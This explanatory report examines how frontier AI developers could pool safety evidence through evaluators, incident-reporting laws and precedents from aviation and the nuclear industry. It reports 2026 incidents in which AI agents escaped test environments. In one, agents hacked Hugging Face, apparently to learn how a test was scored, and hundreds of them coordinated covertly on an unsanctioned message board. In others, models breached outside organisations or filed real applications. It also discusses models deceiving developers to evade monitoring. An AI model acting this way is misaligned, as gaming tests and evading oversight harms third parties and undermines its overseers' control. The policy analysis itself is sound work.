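A rival would also have to trust the evaluator passing on the evidence. METR says it doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A competitor might reasonably wonder whether a firm with such ties was offering reassurance to serve its client, and might be reluctant to show that firm its own evidence.

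Employees' unwritten knowledge would be the hardest to pass on. Apollo can't publish information from its conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An engineer could therefore tell Apollo about a worry over a model, and engineers at another company with the same worry might never hear about it.

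## Can mandatory reports and incident filings supply what voluntary testing misses?

Government testing, the Frontier Model Forum and the embedded evaluators all depend on developers choosing to take part, but laws can require developers to share information. California has required them to report some incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. The EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty on companies that offer the most capable models in Europe. California and the EU also require some filings even when nothing has gone wrong, and these may be more useful for pooling than the incident reports.

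### What developers have to report

California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", which can be one of four things:

- Someone gets at a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
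- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

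Only the deception category could cover a warning sign before anyone gets hurt. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the reporting threshold. That seems a fair application of the text, since no one is known to have been injured and the known damage was far below a billion dollars. For the deception category to apply, someone would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI itself and that this had increased catastrophic risk. California's November lawsuit relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law instead.

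OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but apparently not agents that break into their own developer's systems, which California says also happened at OpenAI.

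New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets a shorter deadline for incident reports than SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the final version, signed in March 2026, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, though the two laws share some key definitions. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office will administer the law.

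The EU's incident categories are the broadest. Companies can meet their duties under the AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that Code sets out what to report and when. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Companies must report harm even if the model led to it only indirectly, or if they only suspect a link "with reasonable likelihood".

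| | California | New York | EU, under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe, plus some deception of the developer | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; urgent reports go to a suitable authority, such as the police | Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
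| Published totals | Annual anonymised report from 2027 | Annual public reports from the new office | No duty in the Code |

The deadlines matter less than they seem to, because they all depend on what the company knows. California's 15 days start when the company discovers the incident, and the EU's periods start when it becomes aware of the model's involvement. In New York, the clock starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York governor signs sweeping AI safety law*, which describes the December 2025 version. No report comes due for an incident that nobody notices, so companies have some reason not to look too hard.

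The reports also differ in how much an aggregator could learn from them. California's form covers the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A company could fill it in honestly in a few lines without explaining the cause. Reports under the EU's Code cover the chain of events, the model involved, a root-cause analysis and any connected patterns, such as data on near-misses. The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have already worked out the cause. The Code largely avoids this by leaving the root-cause analysis out of the initial report. The company can add it in updates every four weeks, and must include it in a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

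### Could an authority warn other developers?

SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the list doesn't include other developers. The reports are also exempt from public-records requests. The law doesn't address whether the office can issue a general warning based on the reports, so a cautious official might well decide not to issue one.

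From January 2027, the office must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. A developer could learn from it, for example, that loss-of-control incidents had doubled. But the information could be a year old, and with such a high threshold there may be very few incidents to aggregate. A reader could easily guess which company was behind a single unusual incident.

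California could also stop receiving some reports. Its Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. A developer could then comply with the federal rule alone, even if that rule sends nothing to California. New York's office can also approve federal alternatives, according to Davis Polk. This would help pooling if one federal body received all the reports and sent warnings back to developers. If that body only collected the reports, the states would have given up their own information about the industry without developers getting any warnings in return.

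The EU's Code comes closer to providing a way for information to get back to developers. Signatories agree to take account of relevant information from the AI Office when they identify their models' risks. This implies that the AI Office will pass some information on, though the Code doesn't require it to. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect confidential information, including trade secrets, so the AI Office probably couldn't forward a rival's report. It might be able to send a warning with the secrets removed.

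Such a warning could have legal consequences for the company that received it. Under the Code, a signatory must update its safety report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds include serious incidents and near-misses involving "a similar model", where similarity depends on what the signatory knows from public or private information. A developer might never learn that agents trained much like its own had escaped from another company's test environment unless the AI Office told it. Once told, it might have to reconsider its own safety case.

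### Filings that don't need an incident

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must file every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries could reveal danger well before a release, because companies often use a model themselves for months before anyone else gets it. If several large developers file every quarter, the office will regularly see how each one judges the risk from its most advanced models, information that no developer has about its competitors.

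The law then makes this evidence very hard to use. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The provision that lets officials pass on incident reports doesn't mention the summaries, and the annual report doesn't have to cover them. The summaries may also have too little detail to combine, since the law doesn't specify their contents. One company could send a probability of disaster and another a paragraph saying it considers the risk acceptable.

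The EU's Model Reports are much more detailed. A signatory to the Code must give the AI Office an unredacted report on each model by the time it puts the model on the market, unless national security law requires redactions. The report has to include:

- a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, with the safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail;
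- all test results relevant to the model's systemic risks, with an account of how the testers drew out its abilities;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out;
- a general description of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months.

This is almost exactly what the developer in the toxin example wanted to know about its rival: what the rival's tests found, how thoroughly it tested, and why it went ahead. The AI Office could compare the two companies' reports to see whether the rival ran an easier test, and ask for more samples if five weren't enough to tell. No other body has a right to this much comparable material from the leading developers, so the Model Reports are the closest thing to a compulsory pool of evidence.

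Model Reports have a serious gap, however, because a company files one only when it puts a model on the market. A company that finds a danger and holds its model back files nothing. In the five-developer example, suppose each developer acts alone and the technology is dangerous. On average, 3.5 of the five tests come back "danger", and those developers hold their models back. The other 1.5 come back "safe", and those developers release and file. If the AI Office took the filings at face value, it would see only "safe" results for a technology that most of the tests had found dangerous. To correct for this, it would need to know which other companies had tested comparable models and not released them.

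The reports also come too late to inform the release they describe. The AI Office receives a report on launch day at the latest, and a company acting in good faith may delay the full version by up to 15 business days if it immediately sends an interim report with its justification. The evidence can therefore inform only later decisions, such as a rival's launch the following month. Signatories must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, so the AI Office would learn of changes after release.

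The Code makes release cascades a little less likely even if the AI Office shares no information. A company can do less testing if it shows that its new model is as safe as a "safe reference model", but it must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards to compare them. Companies automatically have this knowledge for their own models but will rarely have it for a rival's closed model. A signatory therefore usually can't skip tests just because a competitor released a similar model and nothing bad happened.

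It is less clear whether the AI Office can combine the reports. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have to follow it. A small team could read all the reports from that many companies, but they are long and technical. When the Commission published the Code in 2025, the same experts called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and worried that nobody there had the job of studying developments at the frontier. Meta announced that summer that it wouldn't sign the Code. The AI Act still applies to Meta, but Meta's reports may be harder to compare with the others.

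### The test breaches of 2026

In 2026, several AI agents broke out of tests or took unauthorised actions during them. These incidents give some idea of what reporting could have achieved. In the table, "noticed" means the victim or the organisation running the test realised what had happened.

| Event | When it happened | When someone noticed | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three outside organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
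| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 16 July |
| Agents in UK AISI's tests take unsanctioned actions on the internet | July | About a week after the institute published its July results on cheating | August |
| An OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot during training | 20 September | Within minutes, according to California | By 25 September |

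There is no public sign that any of these organisations privately warned other developers before going public.

Anthropic blamed misconfigured tests for three breaches by its models, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The breaches involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, so a fault in just one model is unlikely to explain all three.

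The Hugging Face attack left the most evidence. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions from five days in July. OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face's investigators believed an agent guessed that the platform might hold the test's materials and solutions, and tried to get them instead of doing the assigned task.

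METR's August report on the attack, which examined the agents' reasoning and how they worked together, gives a different motive. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. METR also found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

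The difference between these accounts would affect what a warning should say. A developer that had only Hugging Face's explanation might make sure its test answers weren't online, which would do little about agents that were curious about the scoring or hundreds of agents that had found a way to talk to each other. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its own systems, while evidence from OpenAI's side showed how they had organised themselves and why. An aggregator would do best to issue a quick, general alert and correct it later, much as the EU's Code separates a company's initial report from its final one.

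The lawsuit suggests that many smaller events never became evidence that other developers could use. California's complaint, which no court has tested, alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators and had publicly reported 27 of them. The attorney general also said that OpenAI hadn't given detailed information on dozens of other incidents (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). A count alone would be of little use to another developer, which would need to know what kind of test each agent was in, how it got out and how long it took someone to notice.

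### Which breaches could a warning have prevented?

At least ten weeks passed between Anthropic's first breach and the attack on Hugging Face. How useful a reporting law could have been depends on when Anthropic noticed the breach.

If Anthropic knew by early May, the EU's five-day deadline could have led to a report about two months before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. The AI Office could then have told every developer to check that its test environments were closed off from the internet. SB 53 probably would not have led to a report, for the same reasons it didn't cover the Hugging Face attack. If Anthropic didn't notice until July, no deadline would have helped. Its disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face's. That timing is consistent with Anthropic reviewing its old tests after hearing about the attack, but also with it having known for longer.

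A warning might still not have stopped OpenAI. California alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping before the attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. But if those signs existed, news of Anthropic's breaches could have made them look less like an isolated accident and given OpenAI a better reason to stop the tests while it looked for the cause.

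UK AISI might have benefited even more from a warning in May about agents reaching outside organisations. It left internet access on in its July tests, and the warning would have been a good reason to reconsider. None of the reporting laws is meant to warn government testers, although these testers run the same models as the developers in much the same conditions.

The September incident is different because by then everybody in the industry knew about the danger. OpenAI had tightened its security after July, and California says the company spotted the agent's behaviour within minutes. But the training run didn't stop automatically and continued for another two hours before people stepped in. OpenAI lacked a reliable way to stop the run, and another warning would not have helped.

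In the case of Anthropic's practice visa forms, the model filed real applications in May and again in August. The August filings may have happened because no one had noticed the earlier ones. If Anthropic had known about the May applications, it could presumably have prevented the later ones without hearing from anyone else.

A rough calculation shows how the chance of a warning depends on both noticing and reporting. Suppose three companies have similar breaches before a fourth runs the same kind of test, and each of the three has a 50% chance of noticing its own breach in time to warn the fourth. If every company that notices its breach reports it, the fourth has an 88% chance of getting a warning (1 − 0.5³). But if the legal threshold is so high that companies have to report only one in five of the breaches they notice, each breach has a 10% chance of leading to a report, and the chance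 of a warning falls to 27% (1 − 0.9³).

With that threshold, perfect monitoring would raise the chance to only 49%. If the threshold covered every breach, but companies noticed only one in ten, the chance would again be 27%. A reporting law therefore needs both a low threshold and some way to make companies look for breaches. These figures assume that companies notice or miss their breaches independently of one another, which is less likely if they all use the same monitoring methods.

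*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, concludes that California still needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It notes that the law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, so its reporting threshold could also affect what other states learn. But simply lowering the threshold has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum argues that very broad reporting duties would bury important reports among trivial ones, and that voluntary sharing suits near-misses better. The Forum's members would have fewer obligations under voluntary sharing, but aviation handles near-misses in roughly this way.

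### How aviation collects near-misses

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance on the way into Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks before and had narrowly missed the ground. The United crew reported it to their company, which warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

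The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a programme to collect such reports in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess their mistakes to the body that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over receiving the reports. NASA has no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of something unsafe.
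2. NASA's analysts, who include experienced pilots and controllers, read it. They can call the person to ask for more detail.
3. They remove names and other identifying details.
4. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can fix it. It also puts many of the anonymised reports in a public database and publishes lessons from them in a monthly newsletter.

In return, the FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days and meets other conditions, such as having no recent violations. The FAA can still record the violation. Reports of accidents or crimes aren't protected and go to the authorities with names attached. Aviation therefore uses compulsory reports for the worst events and protected, voluntary ones for near-misses.

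The system has received roughly two million reports since 1976, and by the late 2010s about 100,000 were arriving each year. This volume lets analysts find problems that no single airline would recognise as general. In *Information Transfer Problems in the Aviation System*, Billings and Cheaney (1981) examined the first 28,000 or so reports and found that more than 70% involved some failure to pass on information, mostly in spoken communication. A single airline might have blamed its share of these on a few careless crews.

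However, NASA warns against using the reports to measure how often something happens. People choose whether to report, and a pilot who fears a penalty has more reason to report than one who doesn't. If reports of a mistake rise from 50 to 100 in a year, the mistake may have become twice as common, or a newsletter may have reminded people to report it. The count does give a minimum, since 100 reports of separate incidents mean the mistake happened at least 100 times. The same caution applies to AI incidents. OpenAI's 80 incidents could mean that its agents are unusually hard to control, or that it looked more carefully than its rivals.

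### Would the aviation system work for AI?

Aviation has hundreds of thousands of potential reporters, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. With so few companies, removing the names from a report may not hide who sent it. Trends would also be much harder to find. A problem that appears in one of every 10,000 reports would turn up about ten times a year in NASA's system. If AI developers filed a total of 500 reports a year, it would turn up about once every 20 years.

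But a single report can serve as a warning even when there are too few reports to show a trend. A report from the United crew could have saved the people on Flight 514 if it had reached TWA. Similarly, one report of agents escaping from a cybersecurity test could have been enough for every other developer to check its own tests. A small industry loses most of the research value of NASA's database but can keep the alerts, which are probably more useful for decisions about releasing or testing a particular model.

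The lessons may also transfer less well between AI companies. The two crews were flying the same approach to the same airport, so they faced almost exactly the same danger, but two companies' agents may have been trained quite differently. Alerts would be most useful about things that companies have in common, such as how they isolate a test or how quickly someone can stop a training run.

No AI body yet combines the parts of the aviation system. Like NASA, California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports but doesn't enforce the law. But it can pass the reports to other state agencies, and SB 53 promises no leniency to a company that files one. The EU's Code says that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which offers some reassurance but doesn't waive penalties. The Frontier Model Forum has a confidential channel, and its members may use what they receive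 only for specified safety purposes, such as improving evaluations, safeguards and incident response. The Forum says that it takes no part in mandatory reporting, and warns that companies will share less if sharing a near-miss could trigger a legal duty to report it.

NASA's reports also come from individuals, whereas the AI laws mostly rely on companies to report. If AI engineers, testers and security staff could report directly, the number of potential reporters would rise from a handful to thousands. They could also report problems that managers hadn't heard about or had decided not to write up.

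SB 53 partly provides such a route. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report certain concerns to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised, aggregated information about these reports. But an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who caught an agent escaping a test environment and shut it down in time might not meet that standard, and the United crew's report wouldn't have met a similar one.

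## Why would a developer contribute evidence, and report it truthfully?

A developer has to decide whether to join a pool, whether to report truthfully, and whether to keep running tests that might bring bad news. A rule that encourages one of these can discourage another. For example, if members must hand over every dangerous finding, the pool gets better evidence from the tests they have already run, but they have less reason to run new ones.

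### Joining the pool

Suppose five developers each hold evidence about a danger they share. Each rival's evidence is worth 2 to a developer, and contributing its own means a loss of 5 through staff time, legal risk and reduced secrecy. If all five contribute, each gets evidence worth 8 and loses 5.

If everyone may read the pool, a developer gets its rivals' evidence whether or not it contributes. Contributing costs it 5 and gains it nothing, so each developer withholds its evidence and the pool stays empty, even though each contribution would be worth a total of 8 to the other four developers.

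If only contributors may read the pool, joining can pay, but only when enough others have joined:

| Other developers contributing | Value of their evidence | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 1 | 2 | −3 |
| 2 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 |

A full pool of five developers is stable, because any one that left would lose 3. An empty pool is also stable, because the first to join would lose 5. A developer that has to decide without knowing what the others will do should join only if it thinks each of them is more than 62.5% likely to join. If two members left a full pool together, the remaining three would each lose 1 by staying, so they would have reason to leave too.

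The pool therefore needs at least four developers. If the agreement took effect only once four had signed, none would have to risk going first. A government tester could also help start the pool by offering members its own results. If those results were worth 4, a developer would need only one other contributor to gain overall.

Developers are also more willing to contribute when they have less to lose by it. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought safe harbours could encourage developers to disclose risks early, and that without them companies may have strong reasons to suppress what they know. In the example, a safe harbour that cut the cost of contributing from 5 to 3 would reduce the critical mass from four developers to three. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues, by contrast, that no amount of persuasion will get developers to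 share near-misses that could hurt their reputations, so governments will probably have to make some disclosure compulsory.

A developer that is well ahead of the others may be especially hard to recruit. Suppose each of five developers gives up 5 by contributing. The leader's evidence is worth 5 to each of the other four, and each follower's evidence is worth 1 to every other developer. If all five contributed, each follower would receive evidence worth 8, but the leader would receive only 4, so it stays out. Without the leader, each follower would receive only 3, so the followers stay out too.

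### What economists have found about rivals sharing information

Economists have studied a related question since the 1980s: whether competing firms would share private forecasts of demand or costs before choosing their prices or output. Sharing gives every firm a better forecast, but it also changes how rivals behave, and a firm can lose more from that change than it gains from the better forecast.

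*Duopoly information equilibrium* (Vives, 1984) considered two firms with competing products and uncertain demand. If the firms compete on price, each does better to share its demand forecast whatever the other does, because a rival that learns demand is strong will charge more, which helps the firm that shared. If they compete on quantity, each does better to keep its forecast private, because a rival that learns demand is strong will produce more, which pushes down the price. *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Gal-Or, 1985) studied a market where firms choose their output and found that they would share nothing, however strongly their forecasts were correlated.

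Li (1985), in *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing*, also found that firms competing on how much to produce would share nothing about a condition they all faced, but would fully reveal facts specific to themselves. This is discouraging for safety evidence, because pooling helps mostly with risks that all developers face.

Raith (1996) brought nearly all of these results into one model. *Information sharing in oligopoly*, by Currarini and Feri, explains that a firm gains when its rivals learn more about its circumstances. When rivals learn more about their own circumstances, the firm gains if competitors' choices reinforce each other, as prices do, and loses if they offset each other, as quantities do. A members-only pool makes sharing more attractive, because a firm that withholds also loses its rivals' forecasts. Even so, when *n* firms choose quantities under common uncertainty,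 pooling raises their profits only if a rival's extra output lowers a firm's price by less than 2/(*n* + 1) times as much as the firm's own extra output does. For five firms the limit is one-third, so their products have to be quite different.

It isn't clear which kind of competition AI releases resemble. When one developer delays a model, its rivals are under less pressure to release theirs. The delay then works like a high price, and the theory favours sharing evidence about a common danger. But a delay also leaves customers for whoever releases next. If that makes rivals keener to release, the delay works like a cut in output, and the theory favours secrecy. Both effects are probably present, and their balance could differ from one launch to the next.

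Other assumptions fit AI developers less well. Most of these models assume that firms agree on what to share before they see their evidence, and then report it truthfully. A standing arrangement like the Frontier Model Forum's could get developers to agree in advance, but it can't guarantee that they report truthfully. The models also assume that firms act for profit, whereas much of the benefit from avoiding a catastrophe would go to the public. Even in the ordinary market that Clarke (1983) studied, firms had no mutual incentive to share information unless they could also cooperate on strategy, although society did best when they shared information and kept competing.

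Small groups may find it easier to share than a whole industry. Currarini and Feri found that two firms may exchange forecasts even when their products are identical, provided the errors in firms' forecasts are correlated. The exchange helps the two firms predict what the others will do without informing those others. The gain is larger when more firms are left out, so two AI developers who share successfully might have little reason to expand their partnership into a pool.

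### Reporting truthfully

A developer six months behind its competitors, for example, has reason to overstate the risks they share and understate the risks specific to its own model. If it convinces the pool that a training method they all use is dangerous, the leaders may delay while it catches up. It can also claim that its own safeguards deal with the problem. The two claims are consistent, and rivals can't easily check either one.

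A single false report can matter a great deal in a small pool. In the earlier example of five developers whose tests are right 70% of the time and who follow the majority, each developer's report decides the outcome 26% of the time, when the other four results split evenly. If one developer always reported "danger", the pool's chance of holding back a safe technology would rise from 16% to 35%, and its chance of releasing a dangerous one would rise by the same amount if that developer always reported "safe".

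Developers have more reason to lie when a report has larger consequences. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a dangerous-capability test, and other developers pause work on similar models when they hear about the failure. Under this scheme, a leading company would have a strong reason to hide a failure, while a company far enough behind to have no similar model could gain from reporting one.

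The simplest remedy is for the aggregator to test the models itself, as the American and British institutes do. This works with any number of developers, without waiting for a disaster to show who was right. But the aggregator needs access, skilled staff and enough time before the release. It must also be sure the developer has handed over the version it intends to release. Even then, testing won't reveal near-misses or experiments that the developer abandoned.

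Audits can cover some of that. They deter lying if the chance of an audit, times the chance that it uncovers the lie, times the penalty, exceeds what the developer gains from lying. Suppose a false report saves a company $50 million, auditors check a quarter of all reports, and they catch 80% of the false ones they check. The penalty would have to exceed $250 million, which a voluntary pool could hardly collect from a member. The pool could expel the company, but it would lose that company's evidence, and two expulsions would take the pool of five below its critical mass.

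Auditors also need records that the company can't alter beforehand. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are best placed to see such records, but nobody has yet assigned them to check what those companies report to a pool.

Scoring rules instead reward accurate probabilities. One common rule sets a penalty equal to the squared difference between the probability a developer reports and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the danger appears and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a developer privately believes the probability is 30%. If it reports 30%, its expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. If it reports 10%, its expected penalty is 0.25. The developer's expected penalty is lowest when it reports the probability it believes.

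However, the difference is only 0.04. If understating the risk were worth $40 million to the company, the pool would have to multiply its penalties by $1 billion to stop dishonesty from being profitable. The pool also can't score a risk estimate without an outcome, and it may never find out whether a model that its developer held back was dangerous. Even when models are released, disasters are so rare that the outcomes provide very little evidence of honesty. If each release had a 2% chance of disaster, there would still be a 13% chance of no disasters in 100 releases, so a developer that had always claimed 1% could easily look honest.

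Scoring rules would work better for questions with quick answers. An aggregator could ask each developer for the probability that a government tester will get past its model's safeguards within a week, or that another company's agents will show the same behaviour as its own. Five developers could answer dozens of such questions a year, enough to expose a developer that was badly and persistently overconfident. But good answers to these questions wouldn't prove that a developer's estimates of catastrophic risk were honest.

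Peer prediction can score reports without knowing the outcome. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed scoring each person's report by how well it predicts someone else's. In the five-developer example, a developer that saw "danger" should put the chance that any given rival also saw "danger" at 58%, while one that saw "safe" should put it at 42%. The aggregator converts each report into the matching forecast and scores it against a rival's report. If the rival is honest, a false report raises the expected penalty by about 0.026, so a developer does better by reporting truthfully unless lying brings some other benefit.

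Two developers are enough to run this method, but with only five, who already meet regularly, it could be easy for them to agree to cheat. If all five always reported "safe", each would receive a penalty of about 0.18, compared with an average of 0.24 if they were all honest. The aggregator also has to know how accurate the tests are and how strongly their errors are correlated. A developer that finds a fault that only its own model has will expect its rivals to have seen nothing, so the method penalises it for reporting the fault.

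Because there are so few developers and disasters, a pool would have to rely mainly on direct testing and audits. Scoring rules could add a useful check on forecasts, but peer prediction looks poorly suited.

### Looking for bad news

In theory, a pool might not need to force anyone to disclose. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that silence can reveal bad news when firms can prove what they know. Suppose five developers can prove their models' danger scores, which are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If nobody disclosed, outsiders would assume each model had the average score of 50. The developers with 10 and 30 would disclose to show that their models were safer. The other three would then average 70, so the developer with 50 would disclose. That would raise the average to 80, so the developer with 70 would disclose too. Outsiders could then work out that the remaining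 model was the most dangerous.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this breaks down when outsiders can't tell whether a silent firm has any evidence. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, a test always gives the right answer, and developers publish only good results. If outsiders know a developer ran the test, its silence means the model failed. If there is a 50% chance it ran the test, its silence raises the probability of danger from 50% to 67%. If there is a 10% chance, the probability rises only to 53%. Currarini and Feri note that later work found the same breakdown between competing firms that may or may not know their own costs.

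When a frontier AI developer's system card omits a test, readers often can't tell whether the developer ran it. An aggregator could partly fix this by having developers register each important test before starting it, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, so that a missing result would look suspicious.

But a register does not address tests that a company decides not to run. Suppose a test costs a company 1 and has a 20% chance of uncovering a danger. Fixing the danger before release would save the company 10 in lawsuits and lost customers. The test saves 2 on average, so it is worth running. Now suppose that the company must report what it finds, and that the resulting penalty or delay costs it 8. Finding the danger is then worth only 2, so the test saves 0.4 on average, which is less than it costs, and the company is better off not running it. In this example, the same is true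 whenever the penalty or delay costs more than 5.

Limiting the penalty for what companies report, as aviation does, would help. A requirement to run the test works even with the higher penalty, because the company has to pay for the test either way. But the company can still run a weak version that is unlikely to find anything. The requirement therefore needs to specify how hard testers must try to draw out the model's abilities, and an independent observer may have to watch the testing. The penalties should fall mainly on companies that skip or weaken required tests or conceal the results.

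Liability law can also give companies a reason not to look for dangers. If a court will hold a company responsible only for dangers it knew about, a test result can be used as evidence against it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites research showing that some insurers help their customers reduce liability by hiring lawyers who bury damaging information. It argues that clearer and stricter liability would make these tactics less useful. A company has more reason to look for dangers if it must pay for the harm whether or not it knew about them.

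Pooling itself gives developers another reason not to test for dangers, because they can use one another's results. Suppose there are five developers, and a test for a common danger costs 4 and its result is worth 10 to each of them. Acting alone, each would run the test. If they pooled their results, each would prefer that another developer ran it. If they couldn't coordinate and all followed the same strategy, each would run the test about 20% of the time, and there would be a 32% chance that nobody ran it.

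The aggregator could prevent this by assigning tests to particular members. Giving members different kinds of tests would also make their errors less correlated.

### The nuclear industry's precedent

American nuclear utilities faced similar problems after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. One company's accident had damaged the reputation of the whole industry, and later that year the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of its report, describes how INPO worked at the time:

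1. A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. Two-thirds were on loan from the industry, including some who had joined just for that inspection.
2. INPO graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. It passed on useful lessons to other members without naming the site.
3. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of the 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 would trigger a shutdown.
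4. The industry's mutual insurer, which the utilities own, could read the grades at INPO's office. It charged better sites lower premiums.

The insurance link also keeps companies in INPO. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* states that the insurer requires its customers to be members. The oil-spill commission describes a slightly looser rule, under which a company could leave if it showed the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, but none had ever done so. Honesty matters less than it would in a pool of written reports, because inspectors see the plants for themselves every two years, whether or not the company suspects a problem.

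INPO took time to gain this authority. Some members challenged it in its first five years, according to slides by Wallace, and a review by senior executives then strengthened its powers. From 1984, its inspectors found serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, later ordered the plant to shut down. An INPO panel condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

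INPO's confidentiality has limits. It keeps its evaluation reports private, and its members agree not to use what they learn for commercial advantage. But if it finds a defect that federal rules require a utility to report, it must make sure the NRC is informed, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

The industry's record improved after 1979. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, according to INPO, the median plant produced over 91% and most plants had no such shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen by a factor of seven.

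It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every utility joined, so there are no similar American plants without INPO to compare them with. The NRC was also regulating the same plants, and the operators were meanwhile gaining experience. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The oil-spill commission concluded only that INPO appeared to have helped.

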